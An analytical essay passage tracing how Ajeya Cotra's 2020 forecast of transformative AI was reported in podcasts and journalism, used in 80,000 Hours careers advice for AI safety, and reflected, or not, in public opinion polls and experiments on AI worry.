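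Klein explained at length what Open Philanthropy does, so listeners knew that Karnofsky also gave away money based on the claim he was making. They heard less about his connection to Anthropic. When Karnofsky ended by recommending his wife Daniela Amodei's unfinished book about technology and gender equality, neither man mentioned the company. Two years later, the introduction to Newcomer's podcast *Holden Karnofsky (Open Philanthropy) with Casey Newton* (2023) included both his job and his marriage to an Anthropic co-founder. It was about red lines that would force companies to halt work on models they could not contain, with no mention of when such models might arrive.

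### An hour with the forecaster

Cotra discussed the forecast on the Future of Life Institute's podcast in October 2022, in the episode *Ajeya Cotra on Forecasting Transformative Artificial Intelligence*. The institute is a non-profit that works on the dangers of powerful technologies. The host, Gus Docker, introduced Cotra as a senior research analyst at Open Philanthropy and called her report "perhaps the most in-depth investigation" of when advanced AI will transform the world.

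Cotra stated the result more carefully than most people who repeated it. The report had found a roughly 50% chance that enough computation to train a brain-sized model would be available by 2050, and she had since moved her own median to about 2040. She treated this soft upper bound as a median because similar forecasts had tended to be too optimistic about the pace of AI.

Docker asked Cotra whether she might have "theorized ourself into a corner", since a survey of about 700 researchers had given a median of 2059. Cotra shared Karnofsky's doubts about such surveys. She described a contest run by Jacob Steinhardt, a professor at Berkeley, in which professional forecasters predicted when AI would score 50% on a test of general knowledge and on a test of mathematics. Their median was around 2026, and AI passed both marks in 2022. Cotra said that machine-learning researchers had also underestimated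 the pace of progress. This is a good reason to distrust researchers who predict slow progress on exams, but it is weaker evidence about a tenfold rise in economic growth, which no exam measures.

She also said that the simpler forecasting methods in Karnofsky's table did not differ from hers by "that big of a gap". This understated the difference, since her forecast for 2100 is about four times as high as Davidson's.

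When Docker asked what could slow progress down, Cotra named a shortage of training data as one of the few things that might make her forecast badly wrong. She hoped developers could avoid it in three ways. Once a training run costs a billion dollars, a developer can afford to pay scientists and engineers to write examples. Smaller models can produce material for larger ones. And in some fields, such as chess or mathematical proof, a program can generate endless new exercises to train on. She agreed with Docker that there might be no real experts on the question, and called the forecasting of AI "a very immature field". In the next episode she described how humanity could lose control of AI, a danger that seems more pressing to listeners who have just heard a median of 2040.

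Vox also profiled Cotra in October 2022, according to AI Prophecy Index's *Ajeya Cotra*, an unsigned directory entry that gives the wrong month for the Future of Life Institute interview. The entry lists the headline as *How Smart Will AI Get? Ajeya Cotra Has an Answer*. If the entry quotes it correctly, the headline misstates the question her report addressed, which was when transformative AI would arrive rather than how smart AI would get.

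| Piece | Odds and dates given | Employer | Role of the forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
| The New York Times, Klein's interview, October 2021 | "More likely than not this century" | Named, with its work explained | Essential to the argument, but not described |
| Alexander, February 2022 | 10% by 2031, 50% by 2052, almost 80% by 2100 | Named as a major funder of AI safety | The subject of the essay |
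| Roose, August 2022 | 15%, then 35%, by 2036 | Named | Supporting detail |
| Future of Life Institute, October 2022 | 50% by 2050, then 50% by 2040 | Named | The subject of the episode |

None of the four published an audience figure with the piece. The Future of Life Institute advertised a newsletter with more than 70,000 recipients, but that figure is weak evidence of how many people listened to its hour-long discussion of training computation.

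### Claims without a forecaster

An editorial in *03*, Asterisk's 2023 issue on AI, spoke of AI arriving within "our lifetimes" but did not mention Cotra's estimate. The phrase is convenient because it fits almost any forecast. Cotra's 2020 model gives transformative AI about a one in five chance of arriving within the lifetime of a reader with fifteen years left to live, and nearly a four in five chance within that of a baby born in 2023, who could well live to 2100.

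Open Philanthropy funds Asterisk, according to the magazine's masthead, so a reader of the editorial could absorb the foundation's outlook without seeing Cotra's probabilities or her name. The editors may not have got the idea from Cotra, though. ChatGPT had come out in late 2022, and by 2023 plenty of people who had never heard of biological anchors expected powerful AI in their lifetimes. Readers could test the editorial's claim against a debate in the same issue between Matt Clancy and Tamay Besiroglu about whether AI would cause explosive growth, which Cotra had used to define transformative AI.

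Later journalism for general audiences often had other forecasters to turn to. TIME headlined one article *When Might AI Outsmart Us? It Depends Who You Ask*. Undark's 2024 podcast *Will Artificial Intelligence Kill Us All?* featured two experts with opposing views. One of them, the former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo, put the chance that AI might kill everyone at about 20%, a probability of disaster that Cotra's curve does not estimate. In June 2026, Hard Fork, the New York Times podcast that Roose presents with Casey Newton, held a live discussion of rival visions of the future. The show notes left out Cotra's report and listed three pieces of further reading, which covered *AI 2027* (a scenario that Kokotajlo co-wrote), the opposing essay *AI as Normal Technology*, and the common ground between them.

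Yudkowsky brought his side of the 2021 argument to a mass audience, without giving a date, in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), written with Nate Soares. The book's companion site has a page titled *When is this worrisome sort of AI going to be developed?*. The answer given there is that people can know a technology is coming without knowing when. The example is the physicist Leo Szilard, who wrote a letter in 1939 warning the United States about nuclear weapons but could not have added that the first one would be ready to test in six years.

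Szilard is a persuasive example partly because the bomb worked. Someone who warned of a technology that never came could have made the same excuse for leaving out the date. The comparison shows that a warning can be sound without a timeline, but not whether this one is. Cotra at least gives reasons for her probability, and a reader can accept or reject them.

### The charge of hype

Roose wrote that the sceptics of 2022 thought claims of AI progress were overblown, models like GPT-3 parroted their training data, and true AGI was still decades away. That timeline hardly contradicts Cotra, who even after her update gave about a 40% chance that transformative AI would not arrive before 2050.

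Arvind Narayanan, a computer scientist at Princeton and co-author of the book *AI Snake Oil*, made a more developed case. In the 2025 Hard Fork episode *Meta on Trial + Is A.I. a ‘Normal’ Technology? + HatGPT*, the hosts introduced him as arguing that AI had been "massively overhyped". He was criticizing the general excitement about AI, but one of his arguments bears on forecasts like Cotra's. Cotra described it at the start of their conversation in Asterisk, *Does AI Progress Have a Speed Limit?* The argument is that a self-driving car or a program that books travel has to fail in real conditions before it can learn from its failures. Developers must wait for that experience to accumulate, and the public may not want to be guinea pigs in the meantime.

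Docker had raised a related worry in 2022, that AI scientists would still have to wait years for experiments and regulators. Cotra replied that AI would have its first large effects in areas with little regulation, such as programming, financial trading and entertainment. She said researchers could run more experiments in simulation and save the slow physical ones for the best candidates. DeepMind had trained AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins, with almost no physical work of its own. Cotra expected the physical economy to lag behind the digital one by less than ten years, because AI could also design better robots.

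That reply deals with what happens once capable AI exists. Cotra told Docker that she was forecasting systems that would speed up growth tenfold if their makers sold them freely wherever they were profitable, so slow approval or cautious customers would not by themselves prove her wrong. Narayanan's point about learning from failure is harder to set aside, because it concerns how developers get such systems. A travel program cannot practise by booking a million real holidays the way a chess program can play itself a million times overnight. Cotra's best answer, which she gave on data, is that if coding and AI research supply enough quick feedback for AI to automate them, fields with slower feedback can be automated later. That assumption had also brought her median forward to 2040.

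In his 2026 review of the forecast, Alexander was impatient with a different kind of critic, who finds a flaw in the model and concludes that there is nothing to worry about. He argued that an unreliable forecast can be wrong in either direction, so AI may arrive sooner than it predicts. That is a fair reply to these critics, but it does not answer Narayanan, who gave a reason to expect delay.

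## Outreach and recruitment to AI safety

80,000 Hours, named for the number of working hours in a forty-year career, advises people on how to do the most good with that time. Open Philanthropy is its largest donor. While journalists who cited Cotra mostly wanted readers to take AI seriously, 80,000 Hours wanted some of its readers to change jobs. It therefore mattered whether transformative AI was likely to arrive while they were still working.

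### A forecast within a working life

Hilton's *Preventing an AI-related catastrophe* (August 2022) was 80,000 Hours' longest article on any problem. He wrote it for people who had probably spent some time on the organisation's website but were otherwise new to effective altruism. He expected substantial progress in AI "in the next few decades", perhaps enough for machines to outperform humans at most or all tasks. He argued that this could lead to human extinction or an equally permanent loss of control, and estimated that only about 300 people worldwide worked directly on preventing it. He concluded that this might be the most pressing problem, and the best one to work on for people well placed to contribute. Besides research and policy, he suggested support roles, such as operations management or journalism, and earning money to give away.

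Hilton's summary gives no median year and does not mention the 2020 report, although he thanked Cotra among several dozen people for reviews or conversations. The article itself discussed dates in more detail. According to *Summary of 80k's AI problem profile*, which a reader wrote for a training programme, Hilton described several reports and surveys that tried to predict transformative AI, and one report's author had recently revised her predictions. This was presumably Cotra, whose update had come out earlier that month. The reader's summary concludes that there seems to be a "nontrivial" chance of transformative AI within fifteen years, so people should start preparing.

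That argument works with almost any forecast in Karnofsky's table, since Davidson's 8% by 2036 and Cotra's 35% are both nontrivial. The claim that transformative AI will probably come within a career depends more on whose forecast one accepts. In 2020, Cotra gave a 60% chance by 2064, when a graduate aged 22 in 2022 would be 64. After her update, she gave 60% by 2050, when the same graduate would be 50. Davidson gave only 13% by 2060.

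Hilton guessed that AI had about a 10% chance of causing an existential catastrophe within a hundred years. He drew on other people's estimates and did not break the figure down, but a rough calculation shows how much the risk depends on the forecast. If transformative AI has an 80% chance of arriving by 2100, as Cotra's model estimates, a 10% risk implies about a one-in-eight chance of catastrophe if it arrives. With Davidson's 20% chance of arrival and the same one-in-eight chance of catastrophe, the risk falls to 2.5%, which is still high for a danger this severe.

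Hilton was even less certain about how many people already did the work. He estimated 300, with a 90% range of about 100 to 1,500. If the value of one more recruit is inversely proportional to the number already there, it varies fifteenfold across that range, compared with a fourfold difference between Cotra and Davidson. He also mistakenly exaggerated how neglected the problem was. He estimated that 2020 spending was around $50 million on reducing the worst risks and at least $1 billion on making AI more capable, and he gave the ratio as around a hundred, although $1 billion is only twenty times $50 million.

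Hilton thought progress on AI safety was moderately feasible but was highly uncertain. One reader asked whether the work might do harm, since forecasting, for example, "creates buzz about AI" and could attract investment. Some of Cotra's colleagues had the same worry about publishing her report. Arden Koehler, who edited the article, answered that people who aim at a goal will on average move things towards it, even if they sometimes move them the wrong way. She conceded that the difficulty of knowing what works counts against a career in AI safety, but did not find it decisive.

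### What Karnofsky asked for

Karnofsky was more cautious. He closed his series on Cold Takes with a post called *Call to Vigilance*, "in lieu of a call to action". Given the uncertainty, he did not want readers to rush to do something and then move on. He asked them to take whatever "robustly good actions" they could and otherwise to put themselves in a better position to act when the time came. The previous post compared views of how to make the century go well and listed actions that seemed worth taking under any of them.

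A reader could do all this without changing jobs. The advice suits a forecast with even odds of transformative AI by 2060, which leaves time to build up skills, savings or influence before using them. In a later Cold Takes post about jobs, Karnofsky set out career options in a table and added suggestions for people not yet ready to switch full-time. He also gave advice on avoiding harm and burnout, and told readers to work "intensely but sustainably".

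### Whether a date changes a career

Daniel Kokotajlo, who later co-wrote *AI 2027*, asked Cotra in her *AMA* (2021), an online question-and-answer session, whether dates matter much to people choosing a career. His own median forecast was about 2032. He thought that persuading everyone to move their median there from 2050 might not change much, because people choose what to work on mainly by how important and neglected a problem is, whether they can make progress on it, and whether the work suits them. But he also felt that someone who believed in one date when the other was true would probably make big strategic mistakes.

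Cotra agreed that many people might be affected less than one would expect, but she thought many others, especially those early in their careers, "would and should change their actions substantially". She also said that the difference between 2032 and 2050 would affect Open Philanthropy's priorities.

Age affects how much the forecast date matters to a potential recruit. Suppose a 22-year-old in 2021 planned to get a doctorate, become a professor by age 40 (in 2039) and then train students in AI safety. With a median of 2050, transformative AI would probably arrive after the first students had graduated. With a median of 2032, it would more likely than not arrive before any students were trained, and the 22-year-old would do better to look for a useful job straight away. A 50-year-old accountant considering a donation has less reason to care which date is right.

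Kokotajlo and Cotra both based their judgments on experience and conversation, and neither had data on career decisions. At most, their judgments suggest that a forecast can influence what people do once they are interested in AI safety. The forecast may have little to do with why they became interested.

### Interviews for people choosing a career

80,000 Hours had already introduced Cotra's work to its podcast audience in January 2021, in *Ajeya Cotra on worldview diversification and how big the future could be*. The episode covered timelines among other topics, including the simulation argument and how hard it would be to reach other solar systems. The host, Rob Wiblin, opened by asking listeners to recommend the show to friends, some of whom "might even be influenced into changing what they decide to do with their life". He said many listeners had reported in a recent user survey that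 they thought the podcast had changed their lives, but he gave no numbers.

Cotra told Wiblin that Karnofsky's 2016 estimate of at least a 10% chance of transformative AI by 2036 was based on conversations with Open Philanthropy's technical advisers, who were AI experts and also members of the effective altruism community. By early 2019 the foundation was deciding how to divide a much larger budget and wanted to settle the question, "as opposed to kind of relying a bit more on deference". Cotra expected a fairly simple evaluation of the advisers' arguments, but complications kept coming up and the project grew into the 2020 report.

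80,000 Hours interviewed Karnofsky about *the most important century* later that year. When Cotra returned in March 2023, Wiblin mistakenly told listeners that in 2020 she had given a 50% probability of AI powerful enough to transform the world by 2036. Her actual forecast was 15% by 2036 and 50% by about 2050. Wiblin was asking how her expectations had changed, and she answered without correcting the figure.

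The mistake made the old forecast sound much bolder and her change of mind much smaller. A new listener would have concluded that an expert had given transformative AI a 50% chance of arriving within sixteen years, and that later events had supported her forecast. The programme was careful and had already interviewed her about the same report, so the mistake shows how easily people attach the probability for one year to another.

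Cotra said she wrote the report for intelligent reviewers who wondered whether transformative AI was plausible at all within a couple of decades. She gave them a "somewhat conservative" argument that there might be enough computing power by then for a crude, brute-force approach. By 2023 she was often arguing against exaggerated claims about AI instead. When journalists asked whether an AI's score of 95 on an IQ test meant the end of the world was a couple of years away, she would reply that the AI had seen far more IQ tests than any human, and that people also improve with practice.

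### Reading lists

AISafety.info, a site where specialists and volunteers answer questions about the dangers of AI, includes the forecast in its answer to *When do experts think human-level AI will be created?* The answer begins with the claim that experts on the whole think human-level AI is "likely to arrive in your lifetime". It lists seventeen entries, including surveys, forecasting sites, individual opinions and models, with figures as recent as July 2025. Cotra's report is the first of the three models, with a 50% chance by 2050, which her update moved to 2040. A footnote explains her method using only the computation done by evolution, one of her six anchors, which had a tenth of the weight.

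Like "our lifetimes" in Asterisk's editorial, the phrase means different things to readers of different ages. The same survey of researchers produced medians of 2047 and 2116, depending on how the question was worded, and the site combines them into a median of 2073. Someone aged 20 in 2025 would be 68 in 2073, and someone aged 50 would be 98. The answer ends with a weaker claim than the one at the top, and one that is easier to defend: on most of the forecasts, human-level AI could plausibly arrive while the majority of today's population is still living.

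The site warns about selection bias, because people who expect AI soon are more likely to study its safety. A less obvious problem is that the entries overlap. Cotra appears twice, for her report and for her 2023 median of 2036. Karnofsky's probabilities are listed as an individual opinion, although he drew them mainly from her framework, and Davidson's model extends that framework. A reader who counts the entries that point to this century will therefore count Cotra's reasoning several times.

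Open Philanthropy published a list of staff writings on AI in October 2024, after what it described as a spike in interest in its work. Cotra's 2020 report comes first under "AI timelines". The description gives no date and correctly presents her question as one of affordability. The foundation said that the writings did not represent an institutional view, that "no such view exists", and that readers should generally prioritize its more recent work. The list also includes an article on careers in information security by Muehlhauser and Claire Zabel, who feared that too few qualified people would be available to protect AI and other dangerous technologies.

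80,000 Hours has also replaced Hilton's article with a new one, introduced in *New 80,000 Hours problem profile on the risks of power-seeking AI* (Qureshi, 2025). In 2026 Qureshi advised readers to plan for several possibilities, from AI outperforming people at most tasks within a couple of years to AI taking a few decades to do so. This advice suits a probability distribution better than advice built around a single median would.

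### Who people said they relied on

In October 2022, Sam Clarke complained in *When reporting AI timelines, be clear who you're deferring to* (Clarke, 2022) that it had become fashionable to ask people for their AI timelines and to have an answer. Clarke suspected that only a small fraction of those who answered had formed their own view. In that case, they would treat one another's answers as independent when everything they knew came from "the same (e.g.) ten people".

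Suppose a newcomer hears one well-informed person say that transformative AI is likely by 2050, and rightly doubles the odds. Four independent opinions of the same quality would multiply the odds by sixteen. But if all four people got their view from Cotra, the odds should only double, and a newcomer who multiplies them by sixteen will be far too confident, even if Cotra is right.

In *Deference on AI timelines*, Clarke (2023) reported a survey of 91 users of the Effective Altruism Forum and LessWrong, who named the people they deferred to most, second most and third most. The most common answers were Cotra and the respondent's own "inside view", meaning an independent judgement, each given at least twice as often as any of the others. Kokotajlo, Christiano, Yudkowsky and Karnofsky came next, each named about twice as often as anyone below them. The overall picture stayed the same when Clarke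 gave three points to a first choice, two to a second and one to a third.

Some respondents named "Bioanchors", the 2020 report, instead of a person. Clarke grouped these answers with Cotra, Karnofsky and Christiano, whose views depend on similar assumptions or arguments, in an "Open Philanthropy cluster". A respondent who deferred to all three had in effect named one line of thought three times. Clarke also suspected that some people in the other groups were deferring to someone in one of the main clusters, which would mean there was more deference than the survey recorded.

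Clarke's survey is the best available measurement of Cotra's influence, but it is narrow. Anyone on the two forums could respond, so the respondents were people who cared enough about timelines to fill in a survey, and Clarke thought they were probably not representative even of forum users. They did not say how much weight they gave each person they deferred to, and they may have disagreed about how much thought it takes for a view to count as one's own. One commenter thought that people might not like to admit, even to themselves, that they had no view, and suggested that the survey measured whom people "claim to defer to". Clarke also did not ask whether the forecast had led anyone to take up AI safety.

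Clarke was surprised by how little weight respondents gave to Metaculus and to Grace and colleagues' surveys of AI researchers, but thought this was probably good, for much the same reasons Karnofsky had given. Another commenter noted that Epoch AI, in its own comparison of timelines, had given more weight than these respondents to Metaculus and the forecasting group Samotsvety, and less to Cotra.

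### Whether newcomers should have deferred to Cotra

Cotra worked for the foundation that funded much of AI safety and was the largest donor to 80,000 Hours, which recruited for the field. A newcomer who accepted her forecast, applied for a job through 80,000 Hours and then received a grant would have depended on the same foundation at every step. If the forecast was badly wrong, few people along the way had much reason to find out. Cotra had written the report so that the foundation would not have to rely on its advisers, but newcomers who took her median on trust were relying on her in the same way.

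The reply is that non-experts have to rely on somebody. Few graduates deciding what to do after university can spend months on brain computation and chip prices, and ignoring the question is also a choice. There are good reasons for them to use a forecast from someone who has worked on the question for over a year and published the spreadsheet. In one of the honest answers Clarke offered as a model, the speaker defers to Cotra "because she seems to have thought the most about it". In another, the speaker reports a median from her framework, using their own numbers after half an hour's reflection, and admits not having checked the framework's assumptions.

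Clarke asked people to label borrowed opinions, which they could still hold. Labeling takes very little effort and would prevent one opinion from being counted many times, but it would not show whether the opinion was sound.

In her *AMA*, Cotra distinguished three kinds of disagreement, which helps to show where a newcomer has to trust her. Some disagreements come from a missing fact, for example about computer hardware, and a good research project can often settle them. Others come from an oversimplified part of the model, such as her trend line for spending, and a more detailed model can correct it. The large and persistent ones mostly come from intuitions about how much weight to give each consideration, including the anchors. People find these intuitions hard to explain even to themselves, and she thought changing someone's mind about them often took a lot of time face to face, which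 does not work for thousands of readers.

Newcomers could therefore check her chip prices but had to trust her weights. Her test with equal weights had shown that the choice of weights affects the forecast much more over the next ten years than over the next thirty. So accepting her weights was fairly harmless for judging whether transformative AI could come within a working life, but riskier for deciding whether there was still time for a doctorate.

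Respondents to Clarke's survey named Cotra at least twice as often as Kokotajlo, whose median had been about 2032 when hers was still 2050. Those who deferred to Cotra, the most popular forecaster in this group, were therefore accepting a later date than that of the best-known alternative. People who worried about relying on a funder's forecast mostly feared that it would be too alarming. The foundation's interest in AI may have influenced the forecast, but it evidently did not lead people to the most urgent view available.

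Newcomers could also use Cotra's forecast without fully trusting it, by citing the range of estimates instead of the median. *Red teaming Holden Karnofsky's AI Timelines* reported that the probability of transformative AI by 2036 ran from 2% in the conservative case to 45% in the aggressive one, with a best guess of 18%. For 2100, the range was only 60% to 90%. From these ranges, newcomers would have seen how much the forecast depended on judgement, and that the long-range claim was safer to repeat.

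### A test on machine-learning researchers

Outreach to AI researchers had to persuade people who did not already trust Cotra. In December 2022 Vael Gates and Collin Burns published *What AI Safety Materials Do ML Researchers Find Compelling?*, a small pilot study of how machine-learning researchers responded to introductory materials on AI safety. They picked authors at random from three major machine-learning conferences in 2021 and asked them to read, watch or listen to eight pieces. Around 28 researchers went through all eight and rated each from one to seven on how much they liked it, how much they agreed with it and how informative it was.

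The researchers preferred technical material written for people like them, usually by other researchers. They rated blog posts by Jacob Steinhardt, the Berkeley professor whose forecasting contest Cotra had cited, highest. Next came a talk by Gates about interviews with roughly a hundred AI researchers, and an essay by Sam Bowman on why language researchers should engage with safety. Cotra's piece came second from last, ahead only of a talk by Carlsmith on power-seeking AI. Several participants disliked philosophical approaches and an emphasis on fear, and wanted empirical evidence instead of speculation. Gates and Burns noted that they liked the least popular pieces themselves, as effective altruists generally did.

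Cotra's *Why alignment could be hard with modern deep learning* explains why an AI might end up with aims its makers did not intend. It was a guest post in Karnofsky's series *The Most Important Century*, so the test did measure how outsiders received one part of the series, but not the part on biological anchors. The researchers also saw the first three pages of a September 2022 document of timeline and risk projections, but Gates and Burns did not ask them to rate it. The test is therefore weak evidence about whether the forecast persuades anyone. The complaints about speculation might well apply to the forecast, since Cotra called her own weights subjective, but its numbers and trends might also have appealed to readers who disliked philosophy.

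The exact ranking is not reliable either. One reader calculated that Steinhardt's average liking score was 5.7 and Gates's was 5.4, and that a difference at least this large would arise by chance about 29% of the time. His figure is only a rough guide because he treated the scores as coming from separate groups, although the same people gave both. Everyone also received the readings in the same order, with Carlsmith immediately before Cotra, so nobody can tell from these data whether a participant disliked Cotra's essay or was tired of hearing about catastrophe.

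Commenters on the study made a more basic objection, that Gates and Burns had not asked anyone whether a piece had changed their mind. Steinhardt's posts are easy to agree with because they barely mention alignment and make no explicit claim about existential risk. One commenter guessed that most researchers would read them and carry on with their careers as before. Someone who disliked Cotra's essay might still remember it a year later, which would matter more for recruitment than a high rating.

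The participants also saw the authors' names. Another commenter thought the complaints sounded like judgements of status, since readers may call an idea deep when it comes from someone they respect and speculative when it comes from a stranger. A researcher could separate status from quality by showing the same essay under different names. Gates agreed that status was probably important but doubted there would be enough time, money and access to researchers to test it. If the commenter was right, AI researchers may have found Cotra's forecast speculative whatever its merits, because few of them had heard of her.

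### Other reasons people came

80,000 Hours was worried about AI well before Cotra began her report. In *How AI could create the world's biggest problems*, the organisation says it has argued since 2016 that AI could pose catastrophic risks. It already wanted recruits, and the forecast supplied a figure for an argument already in use. Hilton's article relied mostly on other material, above all Carlsmith's account of AI that seeks power, but also Bostrom's book *Superintelligence*, an essay by Christiano and surveys of researchers about the risk. Crediting Cotra with the career changes of the article's readers would require knowing what they would have done without the paragraphs on dates.

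Cotra told 80,000 Hours that she read Peter Singer's *The Life You Can Save* in high school and started following GiveWell because Singer mentioned it. She read blogs by effective altruists, helped found a student group at Berkeley and taught a course there, which led to an internship and then a job. This is one person's recollection, and she joined before the forecast existed. But if many recruits also came through books, blogs and student groups, a survey of their main influences could easily miss a report they read only after they were committed.

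Jamie Harris, who worked with 16- to 18-year-olds in the UK, described objections from people who did not join in a comment on Hilton's article. The teenagers often doubted whether the future was on track to be good, and hence whether it was worth saving. Others told him they could not imagine being motivated by a problem that felt so abstract. An earlier median would not answer the first objection, but it might help with the second, since a danger expected in mid-career is less abstract than one expected at retirement.

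Money and supervision limited recruitment, however persuasive the arguments were. Open Philanthropy gave away about $350 million in 2021 across all its causes. Cotra explained in 2021 that its grantmakers tried not to assess large numbers of early-career applicants, because each assessment took a lot of work for a small grant. They preferred to fund a senior person who could supervise several newcomers. Hilton named the shortage of mentors as one reason so few people worked in the field. The number of recruits in these years therefore partly reflects how many places were available, and when it rose, new money or new mentors could have been the cause.

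In March 2023, four months after the release of ChatGPT, Cotra told 80,000 Hours that two years earlier she had been unable to persuade academic machine-learning researchers to care about AI safety, but that they were now potentially willing to switch to it "en masse". Her report had been in circulation for about six months at the time of those earlier attempts. She was speaking from memory, and she may have been talking to different people by 2023. But if even she could not win over researchers with the report in 2021, the AI systems they could try for themselves in 2023 are a more likely reason for their change of mind than the report.

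## Public opinion

Most people who encountered Cotra's forecast in blogs, podcasts and careers advice were already interested in AI, so the general public is a harder test of its influence. If the forecast, or the wider claim that transformative AI is likely this century, had changed what the public believes, polls after 2020 should have shown people expecting such AI sooner, or worrying about it more, than they did before.

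No published poll or experiment appears to have tested how the public responds to the 2020 report. The evidence is indirect and comes from polls about AI in general and from experiments that used other dates and warnings.

### What people already expected

Americans expected powerful AI soon even before the report came out. In *High-level machine intelligence*, a survey by the AI policy research group GovAI, 2,000 Americans estimated the chance that machines would outperform people at most work by 2028, 2038 and 2068. The median answers were 54%, 70% and 88%. Cotra's model gives about an 8% chance of transformative AI by 2030 and 46% by 2050. Most respondents expected powerful AI sooner than Cotra did, as three quarters of them gave at least 70% for 2068, while her own view in 2020 was 60% by about 2064.

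The comparison is rough, because Cotra's target is more demanding. The answers also cluster at 30%, 50%, 70% and 88%, which suggests people chose from a few broad options rather than working out a probability. The 195 respondents with a degree in computer science or engineering were less sure about 2068, with a median of 73%.

A later poll gives another reason to doubt that the early dates reflected firm beliefs. Quinnipiac University's *The Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) found that a slight majority of Americans thought AI was developing faster than they had expected. People who firmly believed that human-level machines would probably exist by 2028 would have had less reason to be surprised.

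Swedes were far more doubtful than Americans. In a survey of 1,026 people, *When Will AI Transform Society?* (2025), only 28.4% expected AI to lead to computers or robots that could do all types of jobs as well as humans, and most of those thought it was more than twenty years away. Many still expected medical advances from AI fairly soon, so they were not sceptical about AI in general. The difference may come from the country, the wording or the stricter standard of "all types of jobs". Neither survey can show whether people's expected dates changed after September 2020.

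The Forecasting Research Institute now asks members of the public for AGI timelines alongside experts and superforecasters, as it reported in *Experts and superforecasters update their AI timelines* (2026). It began surveying that panel in the summer of 2025, so its data cannot be used to compare opinion before and after Cotra's report.

### Worry before and after ChatGPT

Pew Research Center (2026), an American polling organisation, has tracked worry about AI since 2021 by asking the same question about whether "the increased use of artificial intelligence (AI) in daily life" makes people feel more excited than concerned, more concerned than excited, or equally both. The latest sample was 3,488 adults, with a margin of error of 1.8 percentage points.

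| Dates of the poll | More concerned | Equally both | More excited | What came shortly before |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1–7 November 2021 | 37% | 45% | 18% | Klein's interview with Karnofsky, October |
| 12–18 December 2022 | 38% | 46% | 15% | Roose's column, August; ChatGPT, two weeks earlier |
| 31 July–6 August 2023 | 52% | 36% | 10% | Eight months of ChatGPT |
| 12–18 August 2024 | 51% | 38% | 11% | – |
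| 9–15 June 2025 | 50% | 38% | 10% | – |
| 22–28 June 2026 | 52% | 37% | 9% | – |

Alexander's essay, Roose's column and Cotra's interview with the Future of Life Institute appeared between the first two polls. The share of people more concerned than excited rose by one point over that period, which could easily be chance. It rose by fourteen points over the next eight months and has hardly moved since.

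ChatGPT is the obvious explanation for the rise, though other things happened in those months. *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) cites a May 2023 statement in which leading AI scientists and company heads ranked the risk of extinction from AI with pandemics and nuclear war. The statement contained no date, so any part of the rise it caused was not a response to a timeline.

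The figures by age do not fit the forecast any better. Adults under 30 are the group most likely to be alive and working in 2050. *Young adults in the U.S. are increasingly wary of AI* (McClain and Park, 2026) reports that 31% of them were more concerned than excited about AI in 2021, 29% in 2022, 42% in 2023 and 55% in 2026. Among people over 30, most of the increase in concern came by 2023.

Pew's question would not detect a small effect, however. If 1% of American adults had come across the forecast in 2022 and a fifth of them had become more concerned than excited because of it, the national figure would have risen by 0.2 points, far less than the margin of error. To raise it by two points, the forecast would have had to reach a tenth of all adults and have the same effect on a fifth of them.

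The question also concerns AI in daily life. Someone can be uneasy about chatbots in schools without having an opinion on whether AI will transform the economy by 2100, and someone who expects that transformation may look forward to it.

### Too fast, and bad for jobs

In 2023, 49% of respondents to AIMS, a repeated survey of American attitudes to AI, thought AI development was too fast, 30% thought the pace was fine and 2.5% thought it was too slow. *AI policy insights from the AIMS survey* compares this with an AI Policy Institute poll in which 72% preferred slowing AI down and 8% preferred speeding it up. In another version of the Institute's question, 15% wanted to speed it up. The 49% and 72% came from similar questions but differ by 23 points, so a rise between polls with different wording is weak evidence that opinion has changed.

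By February 2026, 63% of Americans thought AI was advancing too quickly and 2% too slowly, according to Pew Research Center's *Roughly two-thirds of Americans say AI is advancing too quickly* (2026). In a YouGov (2026) poll of 9–11 May, 71% answered "too fast". When YouGov asked a similar question about three weeks later, 71% of Democrats, 66% of Republicans and 59% of independents thought AI was advancing too quickly.

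These answers reflect what people want more than what they expect. People who expect powerful AI in five years and people who expect it in fifty can both want developers to slow down.

Poll questions about jobs come closer to a timeline because they specify a period. In June 2026, 71% of Americans told Pew that AI would lead to fewer jobs in the United States over the next twenty years, up from 64% in August 2024. Only 5% expected more jobs. Verasight's *68% of Americans expect AI to cause widespread job losses* (2026) reports a poll of 1,000 people conducted on 13–18 May, in which 68% agreed and 11% disagreed that AI would cause widespread job losses for American workers "in the next ten years".

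Roughly two thirds of Americans expect AI to have a large effect before 2036, while Cotra's 2020 model gave transformative AI less than a one in five chance by that year. But the effect they expect is job losses, which would require much less than transformative AI, and people can fear job losses without having heard a forecast. Boffa, Levi and colleagues (2026) surveyed 11,418 people in the United States, Germany and Italy and found widespread pessimism about how AI and automation would affect work, and limited knowledge of the subject.

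### Complacency or alarm

A forecast with a median of 2050 could make the public complacent, since people may leave a danger thirty years away for others to deal with. The forum user who wanted the headline about Cotra's update to mention the 15% chance by 2030 feared this. The forecast might instead alarm people who had never taken the idea seriously, because they would learn that experts expect such AI within their children's lifetimes.

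An experiment can test whether distant dates make people complacent or any date alarms them. In the first case, people who hear a near date should worry more than those who hear a distant one. In the second, people who hear any date should worry more than those who hear none, and the year should matter little.

Political scientists Baobao Zhang of Syracuse University and Anil Menon of the University of California, Merced, ran an experiment on 2,440 American adults in March 2024. They randomly assigned participants to four groups, according to UC Merced's *People Don't Worry About Losing Jobs to AI* (2025). Three groups read a short text in which experts predicted that advances in machine learning and robotics could replace software engineers, legal clerks, teachers, nurses and many others. Each of these groups was given a different year for the arrival of this "transformative AI" (2026, 2030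 or 2060), and the fourth group received no date.

All participants then estimated when machines would take over their own jobs and other people's, and rated how worried they were about losing work. They also rated policies such as limits on automation, job retraining and a universal basic income (a regular payment to every citizen).

The abstract of UC Merced's *Future Shock or Future Shrug?* (2025) reports that nearer dates for transformative AI generally did not increase worry or support for any of the policies. When Menon and Zhang pooled the three groups that had read a date, they were more concerned about unemployment than the group that had not, but held the same views on policy. Of the three, only the 2060 group was significantly more worried on its own. According to ScienceBlog's *Yawning to Unemployment, Warnings About AI Taking Jobs Fall on Deaf Ears*, the 2060 date raised worry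 about job losses within the next decade more than the 2026 date did.

The year 2060, which was Karnofsky's median and is close to Cotra's, worried people at least as much as a date less than three years away. This is evidence against the fear that a distant date makes people complacent. It also mildly supports the idea that any date alarms people, but the alarm did not make them want the government to do more.

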